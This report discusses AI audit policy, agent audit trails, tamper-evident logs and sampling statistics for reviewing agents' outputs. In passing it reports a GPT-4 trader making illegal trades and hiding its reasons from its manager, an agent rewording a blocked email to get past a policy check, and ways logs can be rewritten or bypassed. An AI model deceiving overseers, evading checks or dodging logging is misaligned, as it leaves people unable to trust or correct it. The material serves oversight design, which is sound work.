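Governments have begun to arrange outside audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. These audits cover the developer's safety practices, such as how it tests for dangerous abilities and secures its systems. They will not check whether a shop's agent refused the right refunds, and the duties of firms that deploy agents are separate.

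| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Binding law | Creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from doing AI audits |
| California SB 813 | Binding law | Tells a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Binding law | Orders a study of how to license auditors |
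| White House accord | Voluntary | Six developers promise to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| California Assure Act | Proposed bill | Would station independent auditors inside developers |

Illinois is the only one of these states that requires developers to undergo an audit. Developers must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and update it every year, which gives the auditor something to compare the developer's conduct with. According to the Transparency Coalition, which contributed to the bill's wording, the law includes rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. Because developers must obtain the audit themselves, they will presumably choose and pay the auditor, which is the arrangement that both Gujarat and Enron started with.

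California's two laws instead regulate the auditors. A registry could eventually do part of the PCAOB's job, since a state that can register an auditor can usually also remove it. That will depend on whether anybody inspects the auditors' work. A register alone would not have stopped the false readings in Gujarat, where every auditor was already certified.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

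1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

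This closely resembles how American companies organise their financial audits. Jay Clayton may be part of the reason, since he chairs the government's AI task force and used to chair the SEC. However, it lacks an overseer for the auditors.

The accord originally had no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

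The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the companies have also not settled which "critical areas" the new controls must monitor. A company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably apply, so it could choose an auditor that prefers lenient ones.

None of this is enforceable. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks a public promise to the president risks embarrassment, and perhaps worse treatment from the government, so the accord may have some force. But the companies pick the auditors, pay them and decide what to show them.

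In August, the federal government also agreed with leading developers on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A public examiner can have good reasons to keep test details secret, but when the rules are secret too, outsiders cannot tell which models the government should have reviewed or whether it reviewed them well.

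The California bill would address access most directly by placing auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Meat inspectors and the examiners of the largest US banks already work on site. An auditor who is there every day can notice things that would be left out of documents prepared for a visitor. But on-site auditors may gradually come to see themselves as colleagues of the people they audit, so they probably need to rotate, and somebody other than the company should pay them.

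### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews give a fair idea of what a well-informed outsider can establish.

In its August 2026 report, which covers February to July, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's staff had full access to their own systems and still missed the gap for most of a year, which is a good reason to have more than one reviewer.

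Readers have to trust that the report is complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was moderately reassured that Anthropic had volunteered so many mistakes, but only assuming it had not left out the worst ones.

An outside reviewer with access to non-public material can check some of what would otherwise be taken on trust. For a pilot review in 2025, METR saw drafts with and without redactions and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. For its review of a report on sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received the unredacted text. When it examined the automated research section of the February 2026 risk report, it saw the draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated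 R&D" section*.

During the 2025 pilot, the review process led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. This is partly how good reviewing works, since each side can correct the other's mistakes, but a company could also talk a reviewer out of a criticism. Publishing successive versions helps guard against this. METR did so with its review of the February report and added an appendix on what had changed between versions.

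In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it said Anthropic's August report had understated this acceleration.

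Redaction is less of a problem if the reviewer says whether it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company had withheld important information from the public version except where the report says so. METR's Lucas Sato said that none of the redactions in the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 affected its conclusions. They included details of an "assurance checklist" and longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato thought such redactions reasonable for a public document that was not meant as formal oversight. An audit required by law should meet a higher standard.

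METR also cannot prove that it saw everything, because it can ask for a document only if it knows or guesses that the document exists. So far developers have given it access voluntarily, and they might not invite back a reviewer who was too harsh. A legal right of access would remove that worry.

Drawing on the Gujarat reforms, a legal regime could also have developers pay into a common fund and a state registry assign the auditors. Pure random assignment would be awkward, since few auditors are qualified and each would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits of this kind.

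Back-checks could also solve part of the redaction problem, because a second auditor could see the secret evidence under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion. A back-check could not settle every question, since two honest experts may disagree about whether a risk is "low." But the second auditor could rerun a sample of the tests for dangerous abilities, or check the logs to see whether a classifier was running on a given day.

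## What must be recorded so that an agent's work can be reviewed later?

A second auditor can check whether a safety program was running on a given day only if somebody kept a log. This kind of log, called an audit trail, has to let an outsider reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority, and it must be protected so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. US stock markets have a very detailed audit trail, and most of its parts have an equivalent for AI agents.

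### The life of a stock order

In May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed months to reconstruct the events from the records of many separate markets. The SEC then ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in US stocks and options. Firms report each time they receive an order, send it elsewhere, change it, cancel it or fill it. When one firm sends an order to another, both report it, so an examiner can follow the order from firm to firm. The database also includes the best public quotes at each moment.

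Suppose a broker sends an order to a venue offering shares at $20.00, but the customer pays $20.03. According to the database, the broker sent the order at 10:00:00.010, another buyer took the shares at 10:00:00.030, and the customer's order traded at 10:00:00.090. The $20.00 offer was still available when the broker chose the venue, so the choice looks reasonable.

That conclusion depends on how accurate the clocks are. Brokers must keep the clocks on their electronic systems within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds. If the broker's clock was 50 milliseconds slow, the broker actually sent the order at 10:00:00.060, after the offer had gone. The timestamps alone can't settle this case, but they could if the gap were half a second.

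The broker's own files record its reasons, such as the quarterly review that led it to prefer this venue. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of SEC Rule 17a-4, a broker must either keep electronic records on storage that cannot be overwritten or keep an audit trail that can recreate any changed or deleted record.

Together, these records show an examiner which offers the broker could see and why it picked one. Ordinary routing software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so the examiner can read those too. If an AI agent had picked the venue, the database would show the agent's order but not the reason for it.

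### What an agent's record needs

| What to record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The instruction and the limits of the agent's authority | To judge whether the agent did what the customer asked and had permission to do it |
| The versions of the model, prompt and tools | To know which system acted, since any of these may have changed by the time of the review |
| Material the agent retrieved, including its own memory | To tell a bad decision from a sensible one based on false information |
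| The options available | To compare the choice with alternatives that may no longer exist |
| Each tool call, with its parameters and result | To see what the agent did, including attempts that failed |
| Human approvals | To check who approved the action and exactly what they approved |
| The final effect | To check that what happened matches what the agent reported |

Version records are easy to neglect because they seem unimportant until something goes wrong. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which model and prompt were in use, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many firms this information is scattered across configuration files and emails. They propose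 an audit trail that keeps approvals and waivers in the same time-stamped record as technical changes, and have published software for doing so.

A log can list every action and still leave out what a reviewer needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but not what it asked for or what came back. In another of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the wording and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent fixed a problem or got around the check.

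Tests on a benchmark built from telemetry logs suggest that checks on an agent's final answer can miss many failures. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), such checks caught every recorded failure in only 14 of 216 failed runs. In the other 202, linked records of the agent's work revealed at least one failure that the checks had missed.

Ren and colleagues looked for studies of trading agents that recorded time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the intent behind each order, the model version and any human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three.

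### A hotel booking

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent for a hotel in Lisbon for three nights. It must cost at most €180 a night, be within a kilometre of a conference centre, and offer free cancellation. A good log might look like this:

| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Company website | Customer's request. The agent may search freely but needs approval to book |
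| 09:14:03 | Agent software | Model release, prompt version 12, booking tool version 5 |
| 09:14:04 | Agent software | Retrieved from memory: customer likes to stay close to events |
| 09:14:09 | Agent software | Search for rooms up to €180 within 1 km. Hotel A: €150, no refund. Hotel B: €158, free cancellation, 900 m away. Hotel C: €172, free cancellation, 300 m away |
| 09:14:15 | Agent software | Agent proposes Hotel C. Stated reason: closest |
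| 09:14:40 | Company website | Customer approves Hotel C at €516 in total, with free cancellation |
| 09:14:43 | Agent software | Booking request for Hotel C, rate code BREAKFAST. Result: success |
| 09:14:45 | Hotel's system | Hotel C confirmed, €516 with breakfast, no refund |

The customer approved a room with free cancellation and got one without it. The rate code shows where the mistake happened, and the hotel's confirmation shows that it took effect. If the log had recorded only that the booking succeeded, the problem might have gone unnoticed until the customer tried to cancel.

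A reviewer can also see that Hotel B met every condition and cost €42 less for the stay, but that the customer never saw it. Hotel C may have been the better choice for someone who likes to be close to events. Because hotel prices change constantly, a reviewer could not compare the two if the company had not saved the search results.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can use the log to decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it contains. In this case, the rule is that the booking must match the approval, and the field is the cancellation terms.

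The form of the approval also matters. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a click that the agent's own interface logs from a permission that a separate server issues for a specific action. If the booking system had required a permission naming the cancellation terms, it could have rejected the request at 09:14:43.

### Hash chains

After a complaint, the travel company might be tempted to edit its log. A hash chain can make such editing detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, and changing even one character of the data normally produces a completely different code. The chain works like this:

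1. The software computes a hash of the first entry and stores it with the entry.
2. It combines the second entry with the first hash, and computes a hash of the two together.
3. It continues in this way, so that each new hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. From time to time, it sends the latest hash and the number of entries to somebody outside the company.
5. A reviewer later recomputes all the hashes from the first entry onwards and compares the last one with the outsider's copy.

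In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of entry *n* is

*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁*, *n*, *eₙ*)

where *eₙ* is the content of the entry and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Including the number *n* helps a reviewer notice a missing entry.

A toy hash function shows the effect. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Start from zero, and let the entries be the customer's price limit, the nightly rate and the total. Then suppose somebody changes the rate from 172 to 162:

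| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 83 | 83 |
| 172, changed to 162 | 29 | 19 |
| 516 | 57 | 38 |

The last hash is now 38. An outsider who kept the earlier value, 57, can tell that somebody changed the log without seeing any entries. A forger could escape detection with this toy function by adding 97 to an entry, which leaves the remainder the same. The security of a real chain that uses SHA-256 depends on nobody being able to find a different entry with the same hash.

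The outsider is essential because anybody who controls the whole log can change the 172, recompute the later hashes and end up with a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid chain, so the outsider needs the number of entries as well as the hash. Nian and colleagues rank digitally signed logs above hash-chained ones. But a company that holds the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again, so signed logs still need an outside copy.

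### False and missing entries

A hash chain preserves whatever the software wrote, including mistakes and fabricated entries. If the agent originally recorded a rate incorrectly as 162, the chain would preserve the 162. It also cannot reveal an action that the software did not log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

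Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain is valid. The log contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

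Suppose two firms each claim that their agent sent only approved emails. Their logs are identical, but one firm's agent also sent an unapproved email that was never logged. An auditor who reads only the logs must reach the same verdict on both firms, and so cannot safely confirm either claim. Better cryptography would not solve this problem. Zhao would have the auditor answer "undecidable" and name the record that would have settled the matter. The claim is easier to disprove, because that takes only one email from the agent and a complete list of approvals that does not include it.

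The practical solution is a second record that the agent does not write, such as the mail server's log or the hotel's confirmation. Zhao cites a test in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software keeps of its own activity. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) suggests a way to stop an agent from making unrecorded changes. Only one component would hold the passwords and keys needed to make changes, and every change through it would need a log entry. The paper treats the log's completeness as an assumption that depends on guarding those credentials, and does not claim to prove it. This seems right, because an agent that finds another working password can bypass the log.

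### Legal requirements

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, but only for systems the act classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation.
- Article 19 requires the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
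- Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same with the logs under its own control, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise.

After delays, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The hotel agent would probably not count as high-risk. Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading is not on the list either.

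Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Folio reviewed its stock trades poorly for about nine years, and an examiner could not have reconstructed much of that period from six months of logs. A deployer that reviews its agent every quarter would have logs from only the last two quarters to compare.

Researchers, companies and government bodies that met in Singapore in May 2026 went further, setting out ten non-binding principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during a task and afterwards. Developers would build logs that capture tool calls, results and rejected plans. Deployers would protect the logs from tampering, and whoever coordinates a group of agents would keep the agents' records consistent.

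No regulator seems to have prescribed a record format for agents yet. Ren and colleagues found none when they compared the main financial rules in November 2026. The AI Act comes closest, but only for remote biometric identification systems. Article 12 lists the minimum contents of their records, such as the start and end time of each use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also found no standard requirements for monitoring AI systems for incidents.

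In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a draft with seven minimum fields for agents' audit records. Zhao points out that these fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the draft standard without showing the hotel agent's mistake.

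### Playing back a run

A complete record might also let a reviewer repeat the agent's work. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes doing this by saving every response from the model and the tools, then playing them back. During playback, the software answers each request with the saved response instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, it stops at the first event that differs from the original run.

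With playback, the travel company's engineers could change how the booking tool handles rate codes and see whether the same run then produces a refundable room. They would not learn whether the model would choose Hotel C again, because playback doesn't run the model.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes free software that saves each run as a folder of files and exports a signed "Evidence Bundle" for auditors. The paper contains no new experiments. By default, the agent keeps working if the recorder fails. This avoids interrupting customers but leaves a gap in the evidence, so an agent that can spend money should probably stop instead.

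Organising an agent's files seems to matter a great deal. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested records from agents that write trading strategies. With structured records, the tests retrieved all the evidence sought and replayed all 44 decisions. With unorganised files, they retrieved 43.2% of the evidence and replayed none of the decisions.

### Running the model again

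To find out whether an agent would make the same decision again, a reviewer has to rerun the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented financial tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 (released in 2025) handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools all three times on only 26%.

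In one case, involving a negative trade price, the agent quarantined the record in all three runs but called a tool to alert a person only in the first. A reviewer who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

The number of reruns affects these figures. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Eight runs will all agree 43% of the time. A reviewer can therefore compare two agents only by running each the same number of times.

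The original model may also no longer be available. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gave 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release matched the first on every case, but the third and fourth each matched the first on 29. All the changes were towards caution, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The new decisions may have been better, but a reviewer could not rely on the third or fourth release to reproduce the original decisions.

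Han also found that Claude Opus 5 rejects requests to set its randomness to zero, a setting that earlier models accepted. Even where the setting is available, it doesn't guarantee the same decision every time. A hosted Claude Haiku model with randomness at zero gave a different decision in one of 320 runs.

Han recommends keeping an executable bundle that includes the exact model, data and settings, where possible. A deployer can do this with a model it downloads and runs itself, but one that rents access to a model needs the provider's help. Even with a local model, a rerun may reach a different decision. When Han ran a group of ten agents on a local model with randomness set to zero, two runs of the same case reached the same decision only about 91% of the time.

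For most reviews, the original record matters more than a rerun. A rerun is evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but a customer with a non-refundable room wants to know what happened during that booking.

### The agent's stated reasons

The agent's stated reason for choosing Hotel C, that it was closest, is the least reliable entry in the table. Something else, such as the order of the search results, may have influenced the choice. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader who receives inside information. It made the illegal trade most of the time, and it usually concealed its reason from its manager.

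Stated reasons are still worth keeping because they can point a reviewer to a mistake, but the reviewer should treat them as claims to test. The travel company could rerun the choice several times with the hotels in a different order, then with Hotel C listed as 950 metres away, which is further than Hotel B. If the agent still picked Hotel C when it was no longer closest, distance probably did not decide the choice. This test does not depend on the agent's honesty, but it does need a model close to the original.

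### Work that passes between firms

The hotel booking involved at least three firms: the travel company, the model's developer and the hotel. Each has only part of the record. Han argues that a single important handoff without a record prevents a full reconstruction, however good the other records are. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident are often spread across several organisations.

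Finding the cause of a failure is hard even when the messages between agents are available. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Stock markets deal with this by requiring both the sender and the receiver of an order to report it. Firms that use agents could agree to attach the same reference number to each request and its reply, and to keep both for the same length of time. Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers of this kind. But without a legal duty to cooperate, a large hotel chain or model developer may refuse, and a travel company may have little power to make them.

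### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough for a reviewer is also useful to a thief. The hotel agent's log shows where the customer will be on particular nights, and might include passport and card details. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes work out whom the codes refer to. The Consolidated Audit Trail now holds less personal data because in 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years.

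*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete personal data without breaking a hash chain. The system encrypts the sensitive details and computes the chain from hashes of them. When the details are no longer needed, it erases them and keeps the hashes, so the chain remains valid. However, somebody could still work out a short detail, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing, and later deleting that value along with the details, would prevent this.

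Logging seems to take little storage and add little delay. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a record of eight events took up about 1.1 kilobytes, so records of a million such tasks would need roughly a gigabyte. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks and records each tool call before it runs, far less than the seconds a model often takes to respond.

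Tasks that involve long documents need far more space. If the log for each task included 500 kilobytes of retrieved material, a million tasks would fill 500 gigabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that material would cost only $10 a month. Securing the logs and paying people to read them would cost much more.

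## How many outputs must be checked, and how often?

Suppose the travel company's agent makes 60,000 hotel bookings a quarter, and a booking counts as an error if it breaks one of the customer's conditions. With good logs, a person can check any booking, but if each check takes five minutes, checking all of them would keep about ten people busy full time. A random sample of a few hundred bookings will almost certainly reveal a common error, but showing that an error is extremely rare can require checking more bookings than the agent makes in a year.

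### Finding at least one error

If a share *p* of bookings contain an error, a randomly chosen booking is fine with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random bookings are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of outputs contain errors, a check of 100 outputs has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% do, the chance is only 10%, so a clean sample of 100 is weak evidence against an error rate that low.

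The formula also gives an upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

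| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Compared with 60,000 bookings a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.5% of them |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% of them |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Half of them |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Five quarters' worth |

If the reviewer finds one error in 3,000 checks instead of none, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

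The last row is out of reach because the agent makes only 240,000 bookings a year. The company could check every booking and find every error, but an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 would still have a 9% chance of making none that year. For harms that rare and serious, the company needs controls that prevent the errors, because it cannot wait for a sample to reveal them.

The number of checks needed depends very little on the number of bookings. An agent that makes 6 million bookings a quarter needs about 3,000 clean checks to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. A rule that made every firm check 5% of its agent's bookings would therefore be badly designed, because it would require 300,000 checks from that firm and only 100 from a small agency with 2,000 bookings.

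### Comparing two error rates

A review often has to answer a comparative question, such as whether the agent makes more mistakes than the staff it replaced. This takes many more checks. Suppose the staff get 2% of bookings wrong and the agent gets 3% wrong. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its "power") and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of bookings it must check on each side is roughly

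*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 2% and 3%, *n* is about 3,800. By contrast, 150 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the rate is 2%.

A single bad booking is enough to show that errors occur, but comparing the agent with the staff requires a gap between their error counts that is too large to be luck. If the staff get 2% of bookings wrong and the agent 3%, then in 3,800 bookings each, the staff should make about 76 errors and the agent about 114. Chance typically shifts the gap between the counts by about 14, so a gap of 38 stands out. Smaller differences take many more bookings to detect, and telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 on each side.

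Two versions of an agent are easier to compare, because the company can run both on the same saved requests without making real bookings. Only the requests on which one version succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If the new version repeats all the old one's mistakes and adds some of its own, about 800 requests are enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one. If it repeats only half of them, the company needs about 2,400.

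### Checking more of the high-stakes bookings

A purely random sample of 3,000 would contain mostly simple bookings. The company can instead divide bookings by type, sample each type separately, and check a larger share of the ones where mistakes cost the most. These figures are invented:

| Type | Bookings | Checked | Errors found | Bookings each check represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
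| Simple stays | 48,000 | 1,500 | 15 | 32 | 480 |
| Changes and cancellations | 9,000 | 900 | 36 | 10 | 360 |
| Large groups | 3,000 | 600 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| Total | 60,000 | 3,000 | 87 | | 1,020 |

The reviewer found errors in 87 of 3,000 checks, or 2.9%, but this overstates the error rate because the sample contains too many difficult bookings. To correct for this, the company multiplies each error by the number of bookings its check represents. This gives an estimated total of 1,020 errors in 60,000 bookings, or 1.7%.

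The extra checks on groups barely reduce overall precision. The 1.7% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, the same as for a simple random sample of 3,000. But a simple random sample would contain only about 150 group bookings, so the margin on their 6% error rate would be nearly four points instead of two.

Reweighting works only if the company chose the bookings at random within each type. The company should also investigate customers' complaints, but keep them out of the estimate, because customers complain about the errors they notice and nobody knows what share of all errors those are.

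### Monitoring between reviews

If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4% just after a quarterly review, the agent would make about 1,200 extra errors before the next one. A control chart can help the company notice the increase sooner. Suppose a reviewer checks 500 random bookings a week, which takes one person about 42 hours at five minutes each. At the usual 2% error rate, the reviewer should find 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 3.1. The company sets its alarm three standard deviations above the average, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes as the typical limit. This limit is 19.4, so the alarm goes off at 20 errors.

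At an error rate of 2%, the chart would raise a false alarm about once in six years. If the rate doubled to 4%, the chart would have a 53% chance of raising the alarm each week, so the company would typically learn of the problem within about two weeks, after fewer than 200 extra errors.

The chart is much slower to detect a small rise. At 3%, the chance of an alarm is only 12% a week, so the average wait is eight weeks. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, describes CUSUM as effective for subtle, gradual changes. The company might subtract 12.5 from each week's errors, keep a running total that never falls below zero, and investigate when the total passes 10. Weekly counts of 15, 16, 14 and 17 would produce totals of 2.5, 6, 7.5 and 12. The alarm would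 go off in the fourth week, although no single week reached 20 errors.

Neither chart can show that the usual error rate is too high. An agent that has always got 2% of bookings wrong will look stable, even if a rival's agent gets only 0.5% wrong.

### After an update

Suppose the company has 3,000 clean checks and the developer then replaces the model. After 100 clean checks of the new version, the upper bound on its error rate is 3%, compared with 0.1% for the old one. The earlier record is a reason for some optimism, but the company can't add the old checks to the new ones, because an update can introduce mistakes the old version never made.

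The company should start checking the new version as soon as it is released rather than wait for the next quarterly review. The agent makes about 660 bookings a day, so checking every booking for the first five days would produce more than 3,000 checks. The company could also limit the new version to a small share of customers until it has enough results. A firm whose agent changes every week may never collect enough evidence to rule out rare errors in any one version.

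### Errors that come in groups

The formulas assume that errors in different bookings are independent, but real errors often share a cause. If the agent misreads one hotel's rate code, it may get every booking at that hotel wrong, and a reviewer would then learn little more from checking ten of those bookings than from checking one.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If *n* checks fall into groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same group, the sample is worth about

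*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent checks. Suppose the 3,000 checks consist of ten bookings at each of 300 hotels, and *r* is 0.2. They are worth only about 1,070 independent checks, so a clean result rules out a rate of roughly 1 in 360 instead of 1 in 1,000. The company can reduce the problem by spreading its checks over more hotels. Grouped errors have one advantage, which is that a reviewer who finds one can search the logs for the same rate code and find the rest.

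### Correcting for a reviewer's mistakes

Reviewers also make mistakes, of two kinds. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of correct bookings that the reviewer passes. The observed error rate includes both the real errors caught and the correct bookings wrongly flagged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

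Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of bookings, the true error rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.3%. If this reviewer checked all 60,000 bookings, about 610 of the 1,200 flags would be real errors and 590 would be false alarms. The reviewer would also miss about 150 errors.

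Epidemiologists developed this correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that judge other models' answers. The paper estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases that people have also judged, and shows how to include the uncertainty of those estimates in the result.

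That uncertainty is a serious problem when errors are rare. If the reviewer's specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would fall from 1.3% to 0.6%. At 98% it would be zero. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within half a point requires about 1,500 bookings that people have verified as correct. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 calibration cases narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points, which is still far too wide for an agent that gets 2% of bookings wrong.

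A second person should usually recheck every flag, which removes most false alarms. This doesn't find errors the first reviewer missed, so the company should also recheck a random sample of the bookings that passed. Missed errors also make a clean result weaker evidence. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,750 clean checks.

### How well people review agents

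Human judgment is the usual standard for measuring other reviewers, but people miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. A booking that looks complete but has the wrong cancellation terms is also a silent fault.

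A better display may not make reviewers much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

If two people review the same outputs independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many defects both missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently read 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. If every flag was right and the two missed defects independently, the total number of defective conversations would be about 15 × 9 / 8, or 17, one more than the 16 they found between them. The real number is probably higher, because a defect that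 is hard for one person to see is usually hard for another.

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), expert reviewers agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a web agent's run had succeeded. Reviewers should agree more often about a hotel booking with explicit conditions. But if two reviewers disagree about one case in ten, a company can't measure a 2% error rate until it defines an error more precisely.

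### AI models as reviewers

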